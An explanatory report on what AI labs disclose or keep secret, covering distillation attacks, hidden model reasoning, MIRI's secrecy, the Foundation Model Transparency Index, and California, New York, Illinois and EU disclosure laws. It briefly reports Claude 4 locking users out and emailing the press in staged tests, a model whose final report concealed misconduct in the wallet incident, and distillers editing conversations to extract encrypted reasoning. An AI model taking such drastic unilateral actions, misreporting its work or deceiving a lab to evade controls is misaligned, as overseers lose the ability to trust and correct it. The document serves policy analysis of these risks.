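A lab can sue a rival for breaking a contract or stealing a trade secret. But American trade-secret law lets competitors discover a method independently or work it out from a product they obtained honestly, so it doesn't stop them from ordinarily inferring a method from how a product behaves. The law is less clear on distillation, because the distiller has usually agreed to terms that forbid it or lied to get an account. Suing a foreign company that hides behind thousands of false accounts is slow, and closing the accounts is often the only quick remedy.

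A lab depends on its government to respond when a state steals its secrets. Just Security argues that the United States already has legal powers it could apply to Chinese distillation in stages. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's plan would frighten China's labs. Sanctions or criminal charges might deter the next theft, but courts can't undo what an intelligence service has already learned. A lab therefore has to prevent theft by states, whereas it can rely partly on suing domestic rivals after a theft.

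### Why labs hide a model's reasoning

The steps a model works through before it answers are valuable training data, because another model can learn from them how to reach an answer, not just the answer. Labs that sell reasoning models therefore have a commercial motive to hide these steps or show only a summary. Anthropic also gives a security reason, namely that a copied model may have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards.

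Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains how the company protects the reasoning. Developers who build on Claude receive it in encrypted form and send it back with the next request, so the model can continue from its earlier thinking. Distillers found that they could edit the earlier conversation and get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning. The system now checks that the conversation before the reasoning has not changed. This check covers all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on four other models.

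Honest developers also edit conversations, for instance to shorten a long one or to change the model's tools halfway through. They have to either adapt their software or let the system discard the model's earlier reasoning. If the system discards it, the model has to work without it and may produce more text, which the developers pay for.

Anthropic said in October that its safeguards had cut the data that distillers obtained by 90% to 99%, according to EconoTimes. These are early results from the company itself. A 99% cut would shrink a campaign as large as the one Anthropic attributed to Alibaba to 1.5 million exchanges. A 90% cut would leave 15 million, nearly as many as the three campaigns that Anthropic reported in February combined.

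When a lab hides a model's reasoning, users lose a way to check the model's work. In OpenAI's wallet incident, a customer who saw the model's final report but not its reasoning log would have had no reason to suspect anything. Outside researchers also lose evidence about whether a model's stated reasons match its behaviour, and a summary may leave out the step they need. But hiding the reasoning may also help safety. If customers could read the raw reasoning, a lab might train the model to make it look presentable, which would make it less useful for catching misbehaviour. This is a reason to hide the reasoning from customers, but not from researchers who agree to keep it confidential.

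Anthropic also tried a safeguard in its Fable 5 model that altered answers to suspected distillation requests without telling the user. The company apologised in June 2026, and WinBuzzer (2026) reported that suspicious requests would now visibly go to an older model, Opus 4.8. While the safeguard was invisible, a researcher comparing Fable 5 with another model could have mistaken a deliberately altered answer for the best Fable 5 could do. Distillers can now see when Anthropic has detected them, which helps them test ways round the detector, but Anthropic decided that honest users' need to know mattered more.

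### Defences that do not depend on a secret design

Open design, an old principle of computer security set out by the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, holds that a system should stay secure even if attackers know how it works. The system may still rely on a secret key, because its owner can replace a stolen key quickly, whereas replacing a whole design may take years. Anthropic can say publicly that it encrypts Claude's reasoning and checks for edits, since a distiller who reads this still doesn't have the key.

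In *Publish Your Threat Models!*, Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025) apply the principle to threat model documents, in which developers record what they are building, what could go wrong, what they will do about it and whether they did a good job. Most companies keep these documents private. If they published them, customers could see which attacks a product resists and add their own protection against the rest. Outside experts might also notice threats that the developers had missed.

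The document could give attackers a plan, but Kohnfelder and Shostack argue that if a description of the defences helps an attacker much, the product probably has a flaw that its makers should fix. They cite Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz, where secrecy did not stop the creators of the Stuxnet computer worm from learning enough to attack it. They also allow companies to redact a great deal. A company could write that a trade secret protects against a certain threat without revealing the secret, much as banknote printers admit that notes have hidden features without describing them.

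The reply depends on developers being able to fix the flaw, and flaws are often harder to fix in AI than in ordinary software. A filter for dangerous requests will always miss some, and a lab may know of a weakness for months without being able to fix it. Publishing the details during that time would help attackers and give honest customers little they could use.

A well-funded state overcame the secrecy at Natanz, but an amateur or a small criminal group might not have. Secrecy that delays weaker attackers for a few weeks can be worth having as one defence among several, provided the lab does not rely on it to stop a state.

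Kohnfelder and Shostack acknowledge that if a published threat model leaves out a real danger, attackers may take the gap as a hint that the product has no defence there. In their long experience of threat modelling, they have never seen a secure product whose threat model was unsafe to publish even with redactions. But their position paper leaves testing its claims to future work, and their assurance doesn't cover products that aren't yet secure.

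An AI lab could follow most of the advice without helping attackers much. It could state which RAND security level it aims for, which attackers it does not expect to stop, and whether an outsider has tested its defences. It would keep secret the location of the weights, the rules that trigger its monitors, and any weakness it hasn't fixed.

### Facts that help attackers and facts that embarrass the lab

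A lab can sort these facts by asking what an attacker would do differently after reading them. If a lab announces that it has reached only level 2, a foreign intelligence service learns little, because it can probe the defences itself. The announcement might encourage a criminal group to attack, which is a real disadvantage, though the group would still have to find a way in. Most of the harm would be to the lab's reputation, because its customers, its investors and the government would learn that it could not stop a determined state from stealing its best model.

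The name of a server that lacks a security update is different, because an attacker could use it the same day and the public doesn't need to know it.

Many facts both help attackers and embarrass the lab, but they often become less useful to attackers over time. Details of how a hacker got in help other attackers until the lab fixes the weakness. After that, they mainly embarrass the lab, unless other companies have the same weakness. A lab can also disclose an embarrassing fact while leaving out the details that would help attackers. For example, it could admit that its monitoring missed an incident without saying which signal the monitors failed to pick up.

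A fact can be worth money to a competitor even if it wouldn't help a thief or embarrass the lab. A lab may reasonably keep a new, cheaper training method secret for commercial reasons alone, but it should say so. If it calls every such secret a security measure, outsiders will be less likely to believe it when a disclosure really would help an attacker.

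## How a company's aims change what it should disclose

Suppose two labs each find a way to halve the cost of training models. They agree about how close advanced AI is, who might misuse the method and how soon rivals would discover it, but one lab publishes the method and the other keeps it secret. Both may be acting sensibly, because they want different things from AI. One lab's aims may still be better than the other's, but we can't judge either decision without knowing the lab's aims.

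### Present people and future generations

A lab that mainly wants to lower the risk of catastrophe should publish its safety methods, incidents and goals, and a general account of what its models can do. It should withhold late-stage training methods, which would help rivals catch up, and any weights that would let many people do serious harm. A lab that mainly wants people alive today to benefit sooner has reason to also publish its training methods and code, so others can build on them.

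Bostrom connects this disagreement to the question of whose lives count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so if advanced AI could greatly extend people's lives, even a short delay would deprive many people of that benefit. If all generations count equally, a short delay does very little harm compared with human extinction, which would destroy nearly everything of value.

The two views can lead to opposite decisions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose publishing the cheap training method would bring advanced AI three months closer but add 0.1 percentage points to the chance that AI kills everyone. Suppose also that advanced AI would prevent most deaths if it went well. About 0.2% of people die in three months, while the added risk would kill 0.1% on average, so a lab that counts only present people should publish. But if humanity could otherwise last another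 million years, the added risk amounts to an average loss of 1,000 years of human existence, so a lab that counts all generations equally should keep the method secret. If the added risk were 0.3 percentage points, both labs should keep it secret.

The example probably exaggerates how much one publication would speed up AI development. Bostrom is also unsure whether faster development is bad for future generations, because earlier AI might protect humanity from other dangers, such as nuclear war.

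### Power, science and profit

A lab that fears a few people will control advanced AI has a reason to release weights, code and cheap training methods. Bostrom quotes Elon Musk, who said when OpenAI began that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI".

Bostrom himself is less sure that openness spreads power. Once everyone has the same algorithms, the advantage goes to whoever has the most computing power, usually companies and governments that are already rich. Openness helps small groups more if the last step to advanced AI is a new idea, because a small group might add that idea to a shared stock but would have little chance of making every discovery itself. Bostrom also worries that many independent owners of advanced AI would find it hard to agree on limits, which would be dangerous if the technology favoured attackers. A lab with this aim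 should therefore also publish who controls its models and under what rules, which lets outsiders notice when power is becoming concentrated without giving anyone a dangerous capability.

A lab that aims to advance science should publish enough for others to repeat its work, including the data, the training code and the experiments that failed. With only the weights, researchers can experiment on the finished model but can't trace its behaviour back to its training data. Bostrom thinks a lab that opens up its basic research for altruistic reasons probably speeds up the field, though he cites an economic model in which such openness can drive out more private research than it adds.

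A lab that wants profit will also publish some things, because publishing helps it recruit and lets it compare its work with outside standards. A company can also gain by giving away one product if people then need another that it sells, as when software firms give away a program and charge for support. A company that earns money from advertising or computing power might therefore benefit from releasing a model's weights, but one that sells access to the model would be giving away its main product.

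### MIRI's secret research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, concluded that it could best reduce catastrophic risk by keeping most of its research secret. *2018 update our new research directions* (Soares, 2018) announced that the work would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that staff would keep a result inside MIRI unless they explicitly decided to release it, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

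MIRI was looking for basic concepts, and it is hard to predict how other people might use one five or ten years later. Soares wrote that researchers who worried about this had begun to avoid promising ideas. They reported thinking more freely in closed rooms, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. The new policy let them have an idea first and consider its dangers before publishing it. Soares also doubted that early notes would help many people. Most scientists could ignore Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electromagnetism and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to turn them into equations.

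Bostrom thinks secrecy matters most when advanced AI is near. Soares was more worried about publishing if it was far away, because others would then have time to turn MIRI's ideas into more capable systems. Bostrom may be right about training methods, which can soon become common knowledge, and Soares about basic ideas, which may take a decade to have any practical use.

MIRI had no product to protect, so it had no commercial reason for secrecy. Soares expected the policy to harm MIRI substantially by bringing it fewer recruits, collaborators and donations, and less outside criticism. Donations mostly held up. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) lists about $6.4 million received that year, against spending of slightly over $7.4 million. But it also quotes Soares's judgement that the main secret project had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the theory was wrong, the problem was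 too hard or MIRI had gone about it badly.

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reports that when MIRI announced the policy, OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, thought it useful partly because it would show what happens when a research organisation takes this step. The result is hard to interpret, because outsiders couldn't correct work they couldn't see, but research this ambitious often fails when done openly too. MIRI has since made policy and communications its main focus.

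### How much companies disclose

MIRI said openly that it would be secretive. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index to find out what the large AI companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, published in December 2025. That edition was still the latest in mid-October 2026, when Exame covered it in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

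The index has 100 indicators, each covering a particular disclosure. In the third edition, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use and effects. The researchers gather what each company has disclosed about its flagship model, score it out of 100 and discuss the result with the company.

| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Source of information |
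|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | What companies had already published |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from the companies |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from 7 companies; the researchers compiled the other 6 |

The averages aren't directly comparable. In 2024 companies could earn points by putting new information in their reports, and each company did so for 16.6 indicators on average. In 2025 the researchers changed the indicators and made several harder to satisfy. They also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney, which all scored poorly. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half the fall.

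But some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before.

IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Wan and colleagues found that companies disclosed least about training data, training computation, how people use their models and what effects the models have. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key facts about environmental impact. Companies disclosed more about their tests, but none adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Such overlap can make a model look more capable than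 it is.

A company can score low on the index and still be pursuing its aims. The index gives credit for releasing training code and for describing data well enough that outsiders could replicate it. A lab that is trying to slow its rivals for safety reasons might rightly give up both points. But it would have a harder time explaining why it hadn't described its risk tests or its water use.

### Open releases by Ai2, Meta and DeepSeek

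The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, released the weights, training data and code for its OLMo language models. Its researchers argued in 2024 that scientists need such details to study a model's biases and risks. Openness also suits Ai2, which gains influence when others build on its research and has few sales to lose.

Few developers release this much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that most models come without their training code. Mozilla praises a public Swiss consortium for releasing weights, data and code. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions about their documentation,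 and the larger version of the consortium's Apertus model came first with 38 out of 42 points. Its developers designed it to comply with the European Union's AI Act, so legal compliance, as well as a wish to help science, could explain its openness.

Meta released the weights of its Llama models for several years. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly gave commercial reasons for doing so. He said that Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models, so releasing them did not undercut its revenue, and that he wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released as AI approached superintelligence. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights.

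Caution and commercial interest could both explain that decision. Meta was spending heavily to catch up with the leading labs and had more to lose by giving away a strong model. But it had already become less transparent while its models were still open. Stanford HAI notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Meta's index score fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 in 2025. Meta has not given up open weights altogether. The Hindustan Times reported that it released an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer in August 2026.

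DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary advantage, while releasing it earns respect and helps attract talent. Both reasons suit a company trying to catch up with better-known rivals. Releasing the model also lets foreign customers run it themselves if they hesitate to send their data to a Chinese company. But DeepSeek scored only 32 on the index. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused it of training on their models' answers, which would give it a strong motive to say little about its data. Many companies that nobody has accused, however, say just as little.

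The index shows that open weights are a poor guide to how much else a company discloses. Among companies that released weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

### Anthropic's proposal and its practice

Anthropic wants developers to be open about safety but keeps much of its own work on capabilities secret. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it said it generally doesn't publish research on making models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) calls for greater transparency "to ensure public safety and accountability". It proposes a law requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework, certify that they follow it and issue a system card with each model. Lying about compliance would be illegal. The law might apply to companies with annual revenue of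 around $100 million, or with about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending.

The proposal also suits Anthropic commercially. Anthropic already had such a framework, as did OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so the law would be a greater burden on a large rival without one. The law would not require Anthropic to reveal its training methods. Keeping capabilities research secret suits the company even better, because the methods that would speed up AI are often the ones competitors most want to copy. We can't tell from this policy alone whether Anthropic cares more about safety or about profit.

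Anthropic's record on the index is mixed. It prepared its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, the year it proposed the law, so the researchers compiled one for it. Its score fell by five points. However, Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic satisfied almost every indicator that OpenAI did, and some that OpenAI did not.

### Whether labs should always publish safety methods

Bostrom thinks openness about safety is good for present people and future generations. One objection is that many safety methods also make better products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began partly as a way to make AI do what people want. It then helped turn language models into chatbots that millions of people use, which brought in money for more capable models.

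Soares uses two examples from mathematics to show why it is hard to predict which methods will have this effect. Interval arithmetic tracks the largest rounding error a calculation could contain. It makes the result more trustworthy but doesn't speed up the calculation, so a safety method like it would be safe to share. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to the discovery of the machine-learning methods that can, so a safety idea like it might also lead to more capable AI.

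However, sharing a safety method can reduce the total risk even if the method also advances capabilities considerably. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five labs each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one of them finds a method that would halve a lab's risk. If only that lab uses the method, the total risk is about 9%. If all five use it, the total is about 5%. Publishing would do more harm than good only if the method also advanced capabilities enough to raise each lab's risk from 1% to more than 1.8%. A lab that expects such a large effect should hold the method back, but a vague worry that someone might find a commercial use for it isn't enough reason to do so.

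A second objection is that a lab may invest less in safety if rivals can copy the results. If customers will pay more for a reliable model, private safety work can be a selling point, which gives the lab a reason to invest in it. Economists make the same argument about innovation in general, and Bostrom accepts that requiring openness could reduce investment in research.

Labs have a stronger commercial reason to keep work on ordinary reliability private than work on catastrophic risk. Customers will pay for a model that doesn't delete files, but few will pay much extra to make a worldwide disaster slightly less likely, because each would bear only a tiny share of the harm. Labs therefore have little commercial reason to do the safety work that matters most to everyone else, and keeping that work private protects few sales. Some methods help with both reliability and catastrophic risk. For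 example, a monitor that stops a model from using a customer's computing power without permission saves money and may also catch a dangerous model.

Labs do have commercial reasons to withhold such work. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers said it had become reluctant to publish work that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. A competitor could benefit from learning about a new fault in models six months earlier. But much safety research probably stays private because researchers would rather start the next experiment than write up a result that may be minor.

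Labs should publish safety methods unless they have a specific reason not to, such as a weakness that attackers could use or a large expected gain in capabilities. A lab that wants a commercial advantage from a method could use it first in its own products and publish soon afterwards. It should not delay publishing a method that rivals urgently need to prevent an accident.

### Telling principle from convenience

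A safety method is just as useful whether a lab published it out of principle or to attract recruits, but the motive helps predict whether the lab will keep publishing when that becomes inconvenient.

One test of a company's aims is whether it discloses facts that make it look bad. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 reported that, in staged tests involving serious wrongdoing by users, the model sometimes locked people out of their systems or emailed the press. News coverage was often hostile, even though other companies' models might have done the same. Such disclosures are good evidence when outsiders couldn't easily have found the facts themselves, but weaker evidence when the alarming behaviour also makes the model look capable. MIRI's admission that its secret project had largely failed is clearer evidence, since few outsiders could have known and the failure wouldn't have impressed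 donors.

Another test is whether the company loses anything by the policy. MIRI expected to lose recruits and donations because of its secrecy. Meta gave up little revenue by releasing Llama, as Zuckerberg pointed out, and Anthropic protects its products by not publishing capabilities research. IBM's record score is hard to interpret because the three highest scorers in 2025 all sell mainly to businesses, which may well ask their suppliers for this information. A company can sincerely hold a principle that requires no sacrifice, so failing this test only means that outsiders need other evidence.

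A disclosure rule is tested hardest when the company's position changes. Among the six companies that the index has scored every year, Meta ranked first in 2023 and last in 2025. DeepSeek has been open while trying to catch up with the leaders, so nobody knows what it would do with a clear lead. Safety commitments face the same test. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier promises, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

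A change of policy can still be principled, since Bostrom advises becoming less open as advanced AI approaches. The change is more convincing if the company said beforehand what would prompt it. OpenAI warned in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing, as Axios reported, but a warning that general could justify almost any later decision. A company could instead name a capability that would make it stop releasing weights, and list the facts it would still publish after that.

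Outsiders can then compare one release with the next. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) applies 24 of the index's indicators to 41 releases or groups of releases from 17 model families. Comparisons within a family can reveal when a developer stops reporting something. In its 2025 proposal, Anthropic argued that disclosure should be a legal requirement, partly because companies could withdraw voluntary disclosures as their models became more powerful.

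## What the law requires labs to disclose, and how a mandate changes their incentives

A lab with good safety results has a reason to publish them even if no law requires it, because outsiders who hear nothing may assume its results are bad. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that if firms can prove the quality of what they sell at no cost, even mediocre firms will do so, because otherwise buyers would mistake them for worse ones. In 1983 Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure and found that firms below a certain quality then stay silent.

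### Which labs stay silent without a law

In a simple model, many labs have safety quality spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each lab knows its own quality and can prove it to outsiders at a cost c, measured on the same scale. If a lab says nothing, outsiders value it at the average quality of all the silent labs.

Let c be 20. If every lab stayed silent, outsiders would value each at 50. Every lab above 70 would then do better to disclose. A lab at 80, for example, would end up with 80 − 20 = 60. Once those labs disclose, the silent ones range from 0 to 70 and outsiders value them at 35. Now every lab above 55 gains by disclosing, which lowers the average again. The cutoff stops falling at 40, where a lab gets 20 whether it discloses or not.

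In general, a lab at the cut-off t gets t − c if it discloses and t/2 if it doesn't. The two payoffs are equal when t = 2c, so labs below 2c stay silent. All labs disclose when c = 0, and none do when c is 50 or more.

Outsiders value a silent lab at 20 whether its true quality is 5 or 35. If such a lab spends money on safety and improves from 10 to 30, outsiders don't notice, so they still value it at 20. If the law made every lab disclose, the same improvement would raise their valuation by 20. In this model, a mandate therefore informs the public and also gives the weakest labs a reason to improve.

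If the cost of disclosure stayed at 20, the labs below 40 would be worse off under the mandate and the rest would be no better off. But part of that cost arises because other labs don't disclose. Anthropic drew hostile coverage when it described how Claude 4 behaved in staged tests, while labs that published less avoided it. A lab that describes its internal use of models also informs rivals who tell it nothing in return. If requiring every lab to disclose reduced the cost from 20 to 5, every lab above 25 would be better off under the mandate. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law. This may be one reason, although both also have the staff to comply more easily than a small competitor.

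### Where AI labs differ from the model

The model assumes that outsiders know each lab has a result to disclose. But a silent lab may have bad results or may never have run the test, so outsiders can't draw a firm conclusion from its silence. A lab can also avoid bad results by not testing.

The model also assumes that disclosures prove what they claim, but readers mostly can't check a lab's report on its own AI model. It assumes that outsiders reward safety too, though customers who pay for reliability may not punish a lab for saying little about catastrophic risk.

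Finally, an excellent lab may stay silent because its results would help attackers. A law that ignored this risk would force labs to publish information that should stay secret. The laws below therefore send some of that information only to regulators and allow redactions.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) finds that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them report consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

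### The state laws

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025. It applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

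A large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how it tests for catastrophic risk, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of internal use. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The developer also has to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or substantially modifies an old one. A smaller developer's report needs little more than the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how much third-party evaluators were involved. A system card with this information counts as a transparency report.

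Giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can evaluate it does not count as a release. A defender-first release probably does count, because the recipients use the model for their own work. If so, a large lab that gives a new model to 50 selected organisations must publish its risk summaries at that point, even though nobody else can use the model yet.

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Internal use doesn't trigger a public report. If a lab used a model internally from January to June, the state could hear about the model's risks by April, but the public might hear nothing until June. A lab that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise, though it would probably be breaking its own framework.

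New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has largely the same text. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The differences mostly make it stricter. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a developer must describe its practices "in detail" in its framework. To submit summaries on a schedule other than quarterly, it needs the agreement of a new office in the state's financial regulator, which can also write rules requiring further reports or publications. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them, and privately held ones must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more, which outsiders often can't find out.

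Illinois's SB 315, enacted in 2026, requires large developers to have an annual independent audit of their models' risks and the measures against them, starting in 2028. Neither California nor New York requires such audits. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the audit report, and give the state the full report on request. The law applies from 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the duty to have a safety framework, like the audit requirement, begins a year later.

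### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the Act sets no minimum revenue, so it can cover developers that the state laws do not.

The Act sets broad duties, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives a detailed way to meet them. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, accept the Code as an adequate way to show compliance. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

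European regulators see far more than the public does. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice send the Commission's AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model, but they have to publish summaries only when that is necessary to reduce the risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that this duty does not apply to a model that meets the Code's criteria for being "similarly safe or safer". In California, a large developer must publish its framework whether or not doing so would reduce the risks.

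| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, mainly those with revenue over $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
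| Public | Safety framework; report with each release | The same, with a more detailed framework | Safety framework; summary of the yearly audit | Summary of training data; safety summaries where needed |
| Regulator only | Summaries of internal-use risk; incident reports | The same | The same, plus the full audit report on request | Full framework and model reports; incident reports |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
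| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three states also require developers to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The source for the Illinois penalties is Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments.

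### Which incidents labs have to report

California's definition of a "critical safety incident" matters more than its deadline, and it covers four kinds of event. A lab must report unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, if either causes death or injury. It must report harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It must also report a model that deceives the lab to get round the lab's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

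Under SB 53, a lab would not have to report that a foreign state had copied its best model if nobody had yet been hurt. The regulator might therefore learn of the theft only after someone had used the model to do harm. OpenAI's wallet incident almost certainly wouldn't have to be reported either. New York uses the same definition of a reportable incident. The European Code is stricter and requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days even if nobody has been hurt. Its shortest deadline, two days, is for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. In November 2025 the Commission published a standard form for these reports, according to MLex (2025).

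The laws also differ in when the reporting period begins. California gives a lab 15 days from discovering an incident. New York's 72 hours begin when a lab either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a similar rule in Illinois. A lab in New York or Illinois therefore can't gain time by delaying its determination.

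None of these deadlines covers the time before a lab notices an incident, but California asks for the date it happened. Because the report is due within 15 days of discovery, officials can work out roughly how long the lab took to notice. They can ask the lab about a long delay, but they can't fine it for poor monitoring on that basis alone.

California and New York exempt these reports from public records requests, so the public does not see them. Instead, each state will publish anonymised totals once a year, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. The totals can show whether incidents are becoming more common, but they will come too late to warn other labs.

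### Whether the laws can make labs tell the truth

SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The law does protect employees who report serious dangers or violations to the authorities, and it requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

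CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier draft of the California bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed the requirement. The Illinois audits will begin two years earlier, in 2028. If an auditor examines a lab's practices everywhere, California and New York will also benefit, since few labs will run separate safety programmes for each state.

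California's penalties are small for the companies they apply to. Section 22757.15 of the state's Business and Professions Code allows the attorney general to seek up to $1 million per violation, and only from large developers, all of which have annual revenue more than 500 times that amount. Suppose a lab thinks publishing a bad test result would lose it $10 million in sales, and that the state has a one-in-ten chance of discovering the omission. The expected fine for one violation is at most $100,000, so the fine alone would not persuade the lab to publish. The scandal of a lawsuit might well do so, but the state would still have to discover the omission. A European fine of 3% of turnover could matter much more, since it would be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

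The laws also give labs a reason to promise less. A large developer in California can be liable for breaking its own framework, so it can reduce its legal risk by writing a vaguer one. Having to publish and justify every material change makes it more embarrassing to weaken an existing framework, but doesn't discourage a lab from starting with a vague one. New York's requirement for detail should help if officials enforce it.

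There is little public evidence yet of how well labs comply with SB 53. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first incident report as due on 1 January 2027. It showed no report as of August 2026, so outsiders couldn't tell how many incidents labs had reported, if any.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) is a long study of the law's implementation, published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, on 10 November 2026. It treats some basic questions as still open a year after the law passed, such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and which incident reports officials should look at first. It recommends that California improve its ability to evaluate models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that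 fully automates AI research.

The study's title comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended trusting companies' expertise while checking their claims. Singer and colleagues support that approach and see the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy rather than as a finished system. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, another now works for the California office that administers the law, and one of the advisers has moved to OpenAI. They know the subject well, but they also have an interest in how California applies the law.

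The threshold for coverage, currently 10²⁶ operations, may soon change. Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code requires a state department to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". As training methods become more efficient, a developer may be able to build a dangerous model with fewer operations than the current threshold.

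### What federal law adds

The Securities and Exchange Commission separately requires publicly traded companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors, as CNA explained in September 2026. They must describe its nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business. The rule doesn't cover labs whose shares aren't publicly traded. Because it protects investors rather than the public, a listed company might not have to report a dangerous incident that had little effect on its finances.

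Every US state requires companies to notify people whose personal data they have exposed, though the details vary. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against a company that deceives consumers, for instance by concealing a known security weakness or making false claims about its safeguards. The risk of FTC action gives a lab a reason to describe its product accurately, but does not create a general duty to describe it.

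Under these rules, a lab that finds alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public if there was no data breach, financial effect or harm to consumers. SB 53 narrows this gap for large developers when they release a model, but information about models in internal use goes only to the state. Congress has been considering several bills, including one that would require labs to report attempts by their models to evade human oversight. That bill could cover many of the cases that California's definition leaves out.

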